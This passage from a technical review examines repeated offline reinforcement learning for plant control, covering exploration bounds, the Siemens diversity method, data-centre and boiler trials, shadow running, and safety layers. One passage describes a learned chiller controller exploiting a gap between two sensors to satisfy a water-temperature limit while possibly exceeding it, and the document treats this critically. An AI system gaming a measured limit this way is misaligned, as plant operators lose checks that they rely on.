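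where $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". A deterministic policy can explore only a few of the roughly $dH$ independent directions in each deployment. A policy with random choices can explore many at once, but it still can't prepare for stages that no run has reached. Suppose engineers want to learn how to start up a distillation column. If the early policies all trip an interlock while the column is warming, the log contains no data about drawing off product. In the worst case, each deployment extends the known part of the run by only about $\log_d(NH)$ steps.

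With 10 features, 100 steps per run and 1,000 runs per deployment, $\log_{10}(100{,}000)=5$. Ignoring constants, the bounds are 20 deployments with random choices and 1,000 without. At one deployment a month, 20 deployments would take under two years and 1,000 would take about 83 years.

Huang and colleagues also found algorithms that nearly match these bounds, but they need far too much data for a plant. Even with $6dH+1$ deployments, the algorithm for deterministic policies needs a number of runs per deployment that grows as $H^5d^{3.6}/\varepsilon^{2.4}$. For runs of 100 steps, $H^5$ alone is 10 billion.

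Under these bounds, no method can find a near-optimal policy within, say, ten deployments on every problem of this type, however long the runs. A method may still succeed on a particular plant, and BREMEN learned to control simulated robots in five to ten deployments. The worst case also assumes that learning starts without logged data, but many plants have years of records. An owner may be satisfied with a policy that is better than the old rules but far from optimal.

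Some plants are also easier to explore than the worst case. Huang and colleagues point out that the bounds can fall if runs start in states that cover the whole range, or if every state is reachable within a few steps. Changes in the weather provide some of this coverage for a cooling plant by exposing it to hot, cold, dry and humid conditions regardless of the policy, but a start-up procedure has no similar outside source of variation.

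*Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) assumes that each query returns the exact reward and the exact probabilities of the next states, as if engineers had taken infinitely many measurements. Even with this advantage, for some problems whose action values are linear in $d$ features, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to $\log\log d$ to keep the total number of queries polynomial. This growth has little practical effect, since the natural logarithm of the logarithm of a million is only 2.6, but the result proves that no fixed number of rounds is enough for problems of every size.

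### Mixing cautious and exploratory runs

Huang and colleagues outline a way to combine deployment efficiency with safety. In each round, engineers train one cautious policy with an offline method and one exploratory policy. At the start of every run, the controller selects the exploratory policy with probability $\alpha$ and the cautious one otherwise. The average return then falls below the cautious policy's by at most an amount proportional to $\alpha$.

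With $\alpha=0.05$, the cooling plant would explore on one day in twenty. If an exploratory day uses at most 2 megawatt-hours more than a cautious one, average use rises by at most 0.1 megawatt-hours a day. But collecting a given number of exploratory days takes twenty times as long as it would if the plant explored every day.

The limit applies only to the average, so humidity could still exceed 60 per cent on every exploratory day. Those days therefore need their own physical limits. The permitted loss can also add up over many rounds, as it does with SPIBB.

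### Choosing which actions to try

Exploration is more efficient if it targets gaps in the data. Zhang, Tedesco and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Iterative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a sequence of offline policies and changed the usual procedure in two ways. During training, their method gives priority to records from runs with high returns. During data collection, it tries each combination of state and action at a rate inversely proportional to its density in the dataset. If the log had 8,000 records of 6 °C on dry days and 80 of 8 °C, the method would try 8 °C on dry days 100 times as often as 6 °C. On Atari games, the average return rose steadily over the sequence, from 65.4 to 140.2.

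Trying a rare action in a video game does no damage, but on a plant it might, depending on why the action is rare. The old rules may never have set 8 °C on dry days because nobody thought of it, while operators may avoid 9 °C on muggy afternoons because they know it fails. An exploration rule based only on the number of records gives both the same priority, so engineers have to specify which gaps it should not explore. *Active Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Offline Policy Improvement*, by Dukkipati, Ayyagari and colleagues, considers problems that limit both the number of interactions and the regions open to exploration.

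*Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Kushwaha and Dukkipati, 2026) proves that a number of well-chosen interactions proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. According to the paper, purely offline methods need at least $1/\big(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4\big)$. At a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ is 100 million, although such formulas leave out constants that may be large. The proof models uncertainty with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar situations have similar values, and an interlock that trips at a fixed temperature would violate that assumption.

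Engineers can also use a small budget of interactions to choose between policies. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several offline policies and decides during the interaction which to train further. In three simulated mazes, the best offline policy averaged 14.9, and the policy chosen and trained this way averaged 97.0. Another method of further training reached 94.3, so most of the gain came from the additional interaction and little from the active choice.

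### The Siemens method

Najib and colleagues designed their method for plants, where exploration has to stay within limits. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a model of the plant and its rewards on all the records so far.
2. Train ten policies together inside the model, on simulated runs of 100 steps.
3. Run each of the ten policies for 200 steps.
4. Add their records to the dataset and start again.

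Training in the second step maximises

$$\text{average return}\;-\;\alpha_s\times\text{safety penalty}\;+\;\alpha_d\times\text{diversity},$$

where $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_d$ set the weights.

The safety penalty depends on how unusual an action is. The method fits a bell curve to the recorded actions in each situation, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a single action, the score and the penalty are

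$$p(a)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \text{penalty}=\max\big(\delta-p(a),\,0\big).$$

The score is 1 at the mean and falls toward 0 for unusual actions. When there are several actions, the method takes the geometric mean of their scores, so one very unusual action lowers the combined score. The policy can optimise without penalty wherever the score is at least $\delta$. If the recorded water temperature averages 6 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, setting $\delta = 0.5$ gives a penalty-free zone from 5.4 to 6.6 °C.

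Many offline methods instead penalise every departure from recorded behaviour and weigh the penalty against performance. Najib and colleagues consider that trade-off counter-intuitive for safety-critical applications. Their own limit is still soft, because a large enough predicted gain can outweigh the penalty for leaving the zone.

Alternatively, engineers can build a hard limit into the policy. They set bounds on a measured quantity, and the method calculates the range of actions that would keep the quantity within those bounds at the next step. It then rescales the policy's output to fit that range. Suppose a setting is at 68, must not exceed 70, and can move by up to 10 per step. The permitted moves run from −10 to +2, so the policy's strongest upward command becomes +2. This works only where engineers know how the action changes the quantity and the relationship is linear, so it can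 keep a valve position within bounds but not the humidity of a building.

The diversity term rewards policies whose simulated runs visit different states. It uses the smallest distance between any two runs, because an average would be easy to exploit. If nine policies behaved identically and a tenth ended up 10 units away, the average distance between pairs would be 2, although the group would explore only two kinds of behaviour. The smallest distance would be zero.

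The first of the ten policies is trained only for return and safety, without the diversity term. All ten collect data, but Najib and colleagues measure performance only with the first. This resembles the advice to keep a safe policy running alongside exploratory ones, except that the first policy is new in every round.

### The Industrial Benchmark

They tested the method on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that Hein and colleagues built from experience with gas and wind turbines. Its designers wanted it to be difficult in the same ways as real plants, so that researchers without industrial data could test their methods. It doesn't model any particular plant.

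The policy adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. An outside variable, the setpoint, represents something the controller can't change, such as the load on a power plant. The cost at each step is consumption plus three times fatigue, and the two pull in opposite directions. With $p$ for the setpoint, $v$ for velocity and $g$ for gain, the main formulas are

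$$\text{operating cost}=\exp\!\left(\frac{2p+4v+2.5g}{100}\right),\qquad \text{basic fatigue}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{30000}{5v+100}-0.01g^2\right).$$

With all three at 50, raising the velocity to 60 increases the operating cost by 49 per cent and reduces basic fatigue by 18 per cent.

The operating cost appears in the measured consumption only after five to nine steps, blurred and with added noise. The shift setting works best when it keeps oscillating. If the velocity and gain are unfavourable for long enough, a hidden variable passes a threshold and then grows by 10 per cent per step, which pushes fatigue to a higher level. A full description of the state takes 20 numbers, but the policy receives only six of them, so Najib and colleagues also gave their policies the last fifteen observations.

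### Results of the two experiments

For the experiment with hard limits, Najib and colleagues collected the first 1,000 records with random actions that kept the three settings between 30 and 70. The new policies had to stay within the same bounds. For the experiment with the soft limit, a simple controller steered all three settings toward 50, with 33 per cent randomness, much as a technician might keep a plant near a familiar operating point. The costs were as follows, with standard errors:

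| Round | Hard limits, no diversity | Hard limits, diversity | Soft limit, no diversity | Soft limit, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| 1 | 203.5 ± 2.6 | 204.3 ± 2.4 | 199.8 ± 3.4 | 198.7 ± 3.5 |
| 2 | 194.0 ± 4.5 | 190.6 ± 1.0 | 197.4 ± 3.8 | 197.0 ± 1.6 |
| 3 | 189.2 ± 2.0 | 186.5 ± 1.5 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |
| 4 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 | – | – |

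Repeating the cycle helped. Under hard limits, the cost fell by 27.6 over four rounds without the diversity reward and by 33.8 with it. With the soft limit, most of the improvement came in the first round.

The evidence for diversity is weaker. The standard-error ranges overlap in six of the seven rounds, and in the other, the fourth round under hard limits, they are only 0.2 apart. The paper also gives three repetitions per experiment in its text but six in the caption of its results. A 95 per cent confidence interval around the final cost of 188.9 would extend about 21 in each direction with three repetitions and about 12 with six, so it would include 182.7 in either case.

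Costs varied less between repetitions with diversity in six of the seven rounds, and Najib and colleagues see this stability as an advantage. The largest difference, an error of 15.2 without diversity against 1.4 with it, could come from a single failed run. If so, the other runs without diversity averaged about 182, better than the 194.0 with diversity. A plant owner may still prefer the steadier method, because a plant gets only one run.

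Under hard limits, diversity also brought the model's predicted costs much closer to the true ones, which supports the explanation that varied data produced a better model. Under the soft limit, the predictions were about equally accurate with or without diversity.

The reported costs leave out the added cost of exploration, because they come only from the policy exempt from the diversity reward. By the fourth round under hard limits, that policy's cost was 6.2 lower than that of its counterpart without diversity. While ten policies share the running time equally, this lowers the average cost by only 0.6. If the diversity reward raised the cost of each of the other nine by as little as 0.7, the plant would be worse off during collection. The reward gives a net benefit only if the engineers later run the best policy alone for long enough.

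New data were probably more valuable here than they would be on an established plant, because the datasets were small. The hard-limit experiment started with 1,000 records and added 2,000 each round, whereas the earlier *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used batches of 100,000 on the same simulator.

The final policies are also hard to judge because Najib and colleagues don't report which setpoint they used. In *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark*, Hein, Udluft and colleagues (2017) estimated the lowest achievable cost at each setpoint by giving an optimiser access to the simulator's future random events. Their estimates were 142 at a setpoint of 50 and 180 at a setpoint of 80, so a cost of 182.7 would be close to perfect at 80 but poor at 50.

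They also do not report how often runaway fatigue occurred or how often policies left the soft safety zone. The hard limits apply to velocity, gain and shift, so a policy can respect them at every step and still wear out the machine.

### A safety zone that grows with the data

Diversity helped less with the soft limit, perhaps because the soft limit itself encourages variety, as Najib and colleagues suggest. Varied policies spread out the recorded actions, so the bell curve widens and more actions count as normal. They remark that the effect of the safety criterion "will naturally decrease over the batch iterations".

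On the cooling plant, the zone initially ends at 6.6 °C. Suppose the next policy always runs at that edge and adds as many records as the log already held. Refitting the bell curve to all the records moves the edge to 6.8 °C. If later policies do the same with equally large batches, the edge moves to 7.0 and then 7.1 °C. After three rounds, the policy may use temperatures that the original limit would have penalised, even though the engineers never changed the threshold.

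This can reasonably be called learning. The limit exists because the model is unreliable where data are scarce. Once the plant has run at 6.6 °C for a month, the model has a month of data about that temperature, so the original reason for avoiding it is gone. If the zone never grew, the controller would stay close to the old rules forever, the outcome Laroche and Tachet des Combes warned about.

The score depends on how often an action was taken, not on what happened afterward. A month at 6.6 °C moves the edge to 6.8 °C whether the air stayed dry or became too humid. If the reward reflects the harm, the next policy may avoid that temperature, but not because of the safety criterion. If the reward omits the harm, as one based only on the energy bill omits humidity, neither part of the objective stops the policy from continuing.

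A single bell curve can also give a high score to actions that nobody has tried. If half the records are at 5 °C and half at 9 °C, the mean is 7 °C, which gets a perfect score even though it never appears in the log. Interpolating between two temperatures is often harmless, but interpolating between two valve positions may not be, since the flow can be safe at both extremes and cause vibration in between.

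The widening therefore reflects learning only if the plant's response to the new actions, including any delayed harm, could have prevented it. Engineers could arrange this by counting a record toward the safety zone only if the plant stayed within every measured limit for some hours afterward. They could also fit the bell curve to an approved set of records and add each new batch only after a review. Neither safeguard is part of the published method, but both are compatible with it.

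A fixed outer limit is still necessary, because good outcomes at 10 °C don't show that 12 °C is safe. The other experiment had fixed hard limits, which stayed at 30 and 70 in every round. Diversity reduced the cost more in that experiment, although the initial data also differed. Najib and colleagues tested the two kinds of limit separately. Using both would let the soft zone grow toward a boundary that doesn't change with the data.

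### Offline policies as starting points

Ni and colleagues take the case for exploration further in their position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that when a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so. Strong caution in training can make an action so unlikely that it may be hard to recover later, even if new data would show that it is good. They want policies that remember what has happened since deployment, keep some probability of trying uncertain actions, and correct themselves when an action fails.

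A policy with memory can adjust to the results of earlier attempts without retraining. Its rule stays fixed, but it takes those results into account, so it may choose a different temperature in the same weather. On the cooling plant, it could stop using 9 °C after one humid afternoon instead of repeating the mistake until the end of the round. But such a policy is harder to inspect before deployment, because engineers have to check how it would behave after every plausible history.

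Ni and colleagues favour a Bayesian version. The learner considers many possible plants that all fit the log, and gives each a probability. If $M$ is a possible plant, $D$ the log and $h$ the history since deployment, the probabilities become

$$\Pr(M\mid D,h)\ \propto\ \Pr(M\mid D)\,\Pr(h\mid M,D).$$

Suppose the log leaves a 30 per cent chance that running at 8 °C on dry days would use 9.5 megawatt-hours a day and a 70 per cent chance that it would use 10.3. The average is 10.06, slightly more than the 10 that the plant uses at 6 °C, so a policy that minimises only today's energy use will stay at 6 °C. If 30 dry days remain and one trial is enough to show which figure is right, the trial uses an extra 0.06 megawatt-hours on average and saves an average of $0.3\times0.5\times29=4.35$ over the other 29 days. A policy that minimises energy use over the whole period will therefore try 8 °C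 on the first dry day.

The calculation is only as good as the list of possible plants. If none of them includes a protective device that shuts the chiller down at 11 °C, a trial at 12 °C looks almost harmless. Ni and colleagues accept that some caution may still be necessary and that inflated value estimates return once training becomes less conservative. They also note that existing tests rarely measure whether an offline policy can improve after deployment, and that most work on the question has used very simple problems or modified versions of standard tasks.

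### When exploration is not an option

Some plant owners can't accept any deliberate exploration. Hein, Udluft and colleagues wrote for plants where safety rules prohibit online learning because it involves such exploration. These owners need to know how much they can learn from the records they already have.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues argue in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that existing offline methods often depend on undocumented interaction, which developers use to choose training settings, much as the NeoRL researchers picked policies in their simulator. SOReL, the method Fellows, Wibault and colleagues propose, also considers many possible plants that fit the log. It uses the disagreement among them to estimate how well a policy will perform and to choose the training settings before deployment. Ni and colleagues would use the same disagreement to decide what to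 try next.

Another option is to correct a policy's actions while it runs. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) does this for a simulated plant that switches between product grades. A neural network learns to score each action in each situation, with lower scores being better, and its design guarantees that the score is a bowl-shaped function of the action. When the policy proposes an action, the method shifts it toward a safer one with a lower score. It needs no exploration and no retraining of the policy. But the network, like the policy, learns from records, and in this study those came from conventional controllers with many different tunings. A plant that has always used one tuning would have less varied data.

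*Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) builds on LION, an earlier method that lets operators adjust a trained policy while it runs, from close imitation of past behaviour to the highest estimated return. Operators can start with close imitation, change the setting a little, and go back if the plant responds badly. Each setting also adds slightly different data to the log. The 2023 paper adds an autopilot that chooses the setting, which saves the operators work but removes a human check on each step away from familiar behaviour.

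## What working plants have reported and how they guard each deployment

Policies learned from plant records have run in coal-fired power stations, data centres and commercial buildings, and the main trials all reported savings. Few tested what happens when engineers retrain a policy on data it produced. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Successful trials are also more likely to be published than failed ones.

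| Plant | Who carried out the actions | Length of test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power station in Nanning, China | Operators, on the policy's advice | 1 to 1.5 hours per test | Up to 0.52% in combustion efficiency |
| Air cooling in a production data centre | The policy | 2,000 hours in total | 14–21% of cooling energy |
| Google data centres | The policy | Nine months | 12%, rising to about 30%, in energy per unit of cooling |
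| University campus and commercial complex | The policy | Three months each | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy |

### Advice for boiler operators

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system installed at four large coal-fired power stations in China. The system learns from one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors, condensed into one to two million entries. The team left out older records because the equipment had since changed and worn.

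A neural network first learns to predict how the boiler responds, and the policy then trains on a mixture of real records and the network's predictions. Two filters limit extrapolation error. The first adds a little noise to each simulated situation and discards the prediction if it changes too much. The second reduces the reward for combinations of state and action that are rare in the records:

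$$\hat r\ \leftarrow\ \frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,\max(0,\ \ell-p)} .$$

Here $p$ measures how common the combination is, $\ell$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa=0.5$, a combination that falls short of the threshold by 2 keeps half its reward. Limits on quantities such as furnace pressure enter training as a cost whose expected total must stay below its own threshold. A policy can meet that condition and still occasionally break a limit, but in the trials the policy acted on the boiler only through an operator.

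At Nanning, operators followed the policy's recommendations at loads of 270, 290 and 310 megawatts. The largest rises in combustion efficiency over its starting value within about an hour were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent, respectively. Using the maximum biases the result in the policy's favour, because the highest value in any hour is at least as high as the first. More convincing evidence is that unburnt carbon in the ash, oxygen in the flue gas and exhaust temperature fell at all three loads, as they should when coal burns more completely.

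No second boiler ran under the usual control for comparison, so a change in the coal or in the operators' attention could explain part of the gain. Zhan and colleagues calculate that an improvement of 0.5 per cent would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year, but no test lasted longer than 90 minutes. They report no retraining on data recorded under the policy's advice, so the boiler results are evidence about only one round of training and deployment.

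### Direct control of cooling

A later project led by Zhan gave the policy direct control of the fans and valves in a data centre's air-cooling units. In a room with 11 units, the policy chooses 22 settings at each step. The records covered a narrow range of conditions because conventional controllers had produced them, so the team built some physics into the model. One part predicts how the room changes forward in time, another predicts the same change in reverse, and training penalises the model if the two predictions don't cancel out. This restricts what the model can predict where data are sparse, but it can't reveal facts about the plant that are missing from the records.

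The reward also subtracts a temperature penalty for each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. The penalty is proportional to $\ln(1+e^{T-\rho})$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the safety threshold. The logarithm is about 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above it. Overheating therefore lowers the recorded reward, and later training may correct it.

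Because the data centre's owners would tolerate no safety violations, the team compared its method with alternatives on a small test installation of 22 servers and one cooling unit. The production trials, equivalent to 83 days of operation, had no violations. The main results cover energy and safety but don't compare successive rounds of training.

### The two projects with data from many rounds

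Google's first learned system, introduced in 2016, only made recommendations. Google reported that the system cut cooling energy by 40 per cent, but critics faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and by 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling directly.

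Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the successor's improvement over past performance grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. The number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million over a similar period, and they attribute the gain to the additional data. The weather also changed, and an operator they quote praised the system for learning to exploit winter conditions. The baseline was the plants' own history, not a second controller running at the same time. Gamble and Gao don't state how often the system was retrained, and their article is a company's account of its own product.

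Luo and colleagues made a more careful comparison in their two chiller plants. They excluded the first two hours after each daily switch between the learned controller and the conventional rules, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Engineers had also tuned the conventional rules before the trial, which made them harder to beat. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so savings might be smaller in a hot summer.

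This is the clearest case of a plant policy retrained repeatedly on its own data. Luo and colleagues don't give the number of retraining rounds, but one a day for three months would be about 90. Savings grew as the trial went on, which the researchers say may have been due to a better model, software fixes made along the way, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They couldn't separate these effects because each additional policy would have needed its own long run.

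Engineers could have isolated the benefit of retraining by freezing the first learned policy and running it every third day as a third controller. Weather and most software fixes would have affected both the frozen policy and the latest one, so any growing gap between them would have measured that benefit. Each controller would then have run for 30 days instead of 45.

Even without that comparison, the trials show that a plant can go through many rounds without visible deterioration. The learned controller broke limits on measured quantities about as often as the old rules did. But conditions were favourable: the controller explored on about 5 per cent of its decisions, the old rules ran every other day, and a bad policy lasted at most one day before retraining.

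Most deployed systems don't keep learning after deployment. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should do so, observes that many systems have reliable feedback and "still default to fixed policies". Its examples are online services, where feedback means clicks and revenue. There are stronger reasons for caution in chemical plants and power stations, and *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* reports that reinforcement learning is rarely used there in practice.

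### Robots that retrain in the field

Robots provide the closest physical evidence from several rounds of deployment and retraining. Dong and colleagues' tape-hanging arm improved over three rounds of 30 attempts, and newer projects are larger. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that share one policy. Developers first train the policy offline, then send it to the robots, which record their own attempts and any human interventions. Training continues on a mix of the original and new data, and the fleet periodically receives an updated policy.

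Interventions are more useful in robotic grasping than on most plants, because a person who takes over the arm and completes the grasp leaves a record of a correct action for that situation. An operator's override of a chiller may show only that the operator was worried, without showing what the correct action was.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports three rounds of data collection, over about two weeks on site, for a robot that packs bags. After each round, the team reviewed every recorded attempt, removed the faulty ones (under 5 per cent), and retrained on everything collected so far. The team retrained from the same general-purpose model each time, so mistakes from one round could affect the next only through the data. The policy had to succeed in at least 70 per cent of test attempts before the next round began.

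The team also used the policy's failures to decide what data to collect. Between rounds they added 242 recordings of recoveries from failed grasps, bad placements and picking up several bags at once. A plant's engineers could do the same by finding the situations where their last policy did worst and arranging supervised tests in them.

The 70 per cent threshold wouldn't suit plant start-ups. If a packing robot fails three times in ten, somebody picks up some bags. If a start-up policy tripped an interlock three times in ten, the plant would lose days of production and might be damaged. A plant that starts up once a month would also need 117 years to match the 1,401 attempts in the packing team's last round alone. Engineers also can't reset a boiler after a mistake as they can a robot arm.

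### Shadow running

Plants therefore depend on safeguards around each new policy. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, sets out a cautious order for introducing one. Engineers first train the policy and its safety layer in simulation, then try it on a small physical installation. Next, they run it in "shadow mode" at a real site, where it computes decisions from live sensor data while the existing controller keeps running the plant. Finally, the policy controls a non-critical part of the site under supervision. This plan has not yet been carried out.

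Shadow running can verify the policy's decisions but not its performance, although *LC-Opt* describes it as a way for operators to verify performance without risk. If the existing controller sets 6 °C and the policy proposes 8 °C, the meters show the energy used at 6 °C. The policy's mistakes also can't accumulate, because every five minutes it starts from a state that the existing controller produced. Any tendency to drift into unfamiliar conditions therefore stays hidden until the policy takes control.

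Shadow running is good at exposing faults in the set-up. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their controller's choices with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules took an action that the learned controller would have chosen but wasn't allowed to, because someone had written a limit too strictly. They also found combinations of limits that left no permitted action. Facility managers had never had to state their limits so exactly before, and they could easily judge a particular situation but couldn't list every rule in advance.

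A shadow period does not extend the dataset's support, because the plant never carries out the proposed actions. It can also corrupt the dataset if the logging software records those proposals as the actions taken.

### Limited trials

Engineers can limit a policy's first trial in several ways. The boiler operators carried out each recommendation themselves. Google gave its controller a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. Luo and colleagues limited each run to a day.

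A trial has to last long enough for slow harm to appear. Ninety minutes is enough to see whether a boiler burns its coal more completely, but not whether ash builds up on the tubes over the following month. Engineers who retrain after every short trial could complete many rounds without testing any policy long enough to detect such harm.

The limits of a trial also affect what the next dataset contains. If operators follow only the recommendations they find sensible, the log contains no results for the others, and the next policy learns no more about them than the last one did. Similarly, a trial in mild weather produces only mild-weather records, so a good result in October is a better reason to retrain for October conditions than to widen the limits in July.

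### Hard limits in a separate layer

Google's system checks each action twice. The software in the cloud compares the action with safety constraints that the operators have defined, and the data centre's control system then checks it against its own constraints. The second check can provide the outer limit that retraining can't change.

Separate software gives little protection if both layers rely on the same faulty sensor. In one of the plants run by Luo and colleagues, the water supplied to the building had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), measured in the shared pipe. The sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. The learned controller exploited the difference by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of exactly 45 °F in the pipe and saved energy. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, and it may have been, but if the pipe sensor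 was reading low, the water was above the limit and a separate check using that sensor would have missed it.

Whether the water was within the building's limit depends on which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read too high, the water really was at 45 °F. If the pipe's sensor read too low, the water was at 47 °F and outside the limit, even though every check passed. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor to match the pipe's creates another danger, because a request for 47 °F then produces water at 47 °F, and the controller may keep making that request until it has enough new records to learn otherwise. An independent limit of 45 °F on the request would have prevented both problems, but it would also have eliminated the saving.

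A fixed safety layer also narrows the data collected, because it blocks the actions that would show whether a limit is too strict. That is acceptable for limits that protect equipment, but engineers need separate, supervised tests to justify moving limits that are based on habit.

### Correcting actions while the policy runs

A hard limit can only stop an action or cut it back to the boundary. Two 2025 methods from researchers at Imperial College London and Shell try to improve actions that are permitted but poor. Both have been tested only in simulation.

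Researchers tested the convex action-correction method on a reactor that makes polymer at about 350 K. The reaction releases heat and can run out of control at around 365 K. Every half-hour, the policy adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. For each of three tasks (a start-up and two changes of product grade), the researchers recorded 100 runs under conventional controllers.

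The method's neural network gives each action a cost, $\hat c(s,a)$, that reflects how far the polymer concentration and temperature are from their targets. Each correction moves the proposed action downhill on this cost:

$$a_{k+1}=a_k-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In terms of the cooling plant, if the cost were $(a-6)^2$ and the policy proposed 9 °C, a step size of 0.1 would change the request to 8.4 °C. Because the cost is bowl-shaped in the action, there is no second valley in which the correction could get stuck.

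The researchers scored policies on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best:

| Policy | Average over three tasks | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the records | 39.5 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 92.0 | 92.3 |

Implicit Q-learning estimates action values using only actions in the records, and the correction had little room to improve it. During start-up, the correction lowered its average result from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised its worst result from 72.7 to 81.1. For a reactor that can overheat, the better worst case is probably worth the slightly lower average.

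An ordinary network without the bowl shape predicted costs much more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but gave worse corrections. The two networks' corrections to the coolant temperature were often in opposite directions. Luo and colleagues had seen the same problem in their chiller plants. Engineers who release each retrained model based on its prediction error would have chosen the network that gave worse corrections.

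The bowl shape is a property of the learned cost, not of the reactor, so if the network misplaces the bottom of the bowl, correction moves good actions toward a bad one. The cost also measures only distance from the targets, with no term for distance from a runaway reaction. With the imitation policy, faster correction caused some early overshoot, and the researchers had to tune the step size to avoid instability.

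*HOFLON* goes further and does without a stored policy. At every step it searches for the action that maximises

$$\hat Q(s,a)\;-\;\lambda_1\,\Delta(s,a)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\lVert a-a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the action value learned from the records. The second penalises unfamiliar combinations of state and action. To measure unfamiliarity, a network compresses each combination into four numbers and reconstructs it. The reconstruction error, $\Delta$, is small for combinations like those in the records and large for others. The last term discourages sudden changes. Engineers can adjust the three goals separately, which is hard once training has merged them into one policy.

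On a simulated reactor start-up, *HOFLON* achieved an average reward of 13,044, compared with 10,583 for implicit Q-learning and 10,135 for the conventional controllers that generated the data. Each decision took about a quarter of a second, which is negligible because the controller acts every half-hour.

The second test involved a paper machine changing to a much heavier grade. Compared with the conventional controllers, *HOFLON* reduced the typical error in ash content from 0.378 to 0.338 and in moisture from 0.253 to 0.194, but the error in the paper's weight per square metre rose from 0.119 to 0.165. The published results list identical rewards for the reactor and the paper machine, probably because of a copying error, so we can't use them to judge whether the improvements in ash and moisture were worth the larger error in weight. A mill that sells paper by weight might well prefer the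 conventional controllers.

Both penalties in *HOFLON* are soft, so the search will still choose an unfamiliar action if its value is overestimated enough to outweigh them. The method therefore still needs hard limits around it.

Neither study retrained on the data its controller produced, and both methods would change those data. Convex correction pushes actions toward the minimum of the learned cost function, so the next log would contain fewer high-cost actions, and a cost network retrained only on recent records would learn less about them. *HOFLON* stays close to familiar operation, but if engineers retrained its unfamiliarity measure after each round, the familiar region would move with the policy, much like the safety zone in the Siemens method. They could avoid this by keeping the first version as a fixed reference.

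### Returning to the old controller

If a policy misbehaves despite these layers, the plant needs a fallback. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, control could return to the old rules automatically, but the learned controller could resume only when a person at the building-control company flipped a switch. Requiring a person for this step is sensible because otherwise a faulty policy could have taken over again as soon as the old rules had repaired the damage, and the plant might have kept switching between the two.

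Gamble and Gao list related protections at Google, including continuous monitoring for violations, a neutral state to fall back to, gradual transfer to prevent sudden changes, and a human override that always takes precedence.

A fallback helps only if the old controller can recover from the state the policy leaves the plant in. Suppose a policy switches off a chiller on a muggy afternoon and humidity climbs to 62 per cent. The old controller would try to restart the chiller, but a limit on how often machines may start and stop could prevent this. In Luo and colleagues' trials, a chiller could switch on and off no more than once every two hours. The handover should therefore happen while the old controller still has time to recover, which may be well before any limit is broken.

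The old controller also has to stay in working order. After two years without use, its settings may no longer suit the plant, and operators may have forgotten how it behaves. Running it regularly, as in the alternating trials, keeps it tested.

Handovers can also corrupt training targets. Luo and colleagues trained their model to predict average power over the following 15 minutes. If the old rules take control five minutes after an action, two thirds of that action's target reflects the old rules' decisions. Engineers should end every training window at a handover, or the new model will attribute the old rules' results to the policy.

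### Alarms and records of origin

Some faults develop too slowly to trigger a fallback. Luo and colleagues found missing data, physically impossible readings, sensors stuck on one value, sudden jumps, and sensors that used different units from the written limits. Automatic checks caught many of these problems during operation and filled short gaps with earlier readings. People discovered others only when they watched the controller closely or after the plant had rejected it.

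In repeated retraining, an alarm should protect the dataset as well as the plant. With daily retraining, a sensor that sticks on Monday affects Tuesday's policy. *Position* warns that a degraded sensor can poison the learning signal. A plant can quarantine each batch until it passes the checks, and mark filled-in values so that they are not mistaken for measurements in later training. The delay matters little if the plant retrains monthly, but a plant that retrains daily would have to accept policies that are always a day or two behind.

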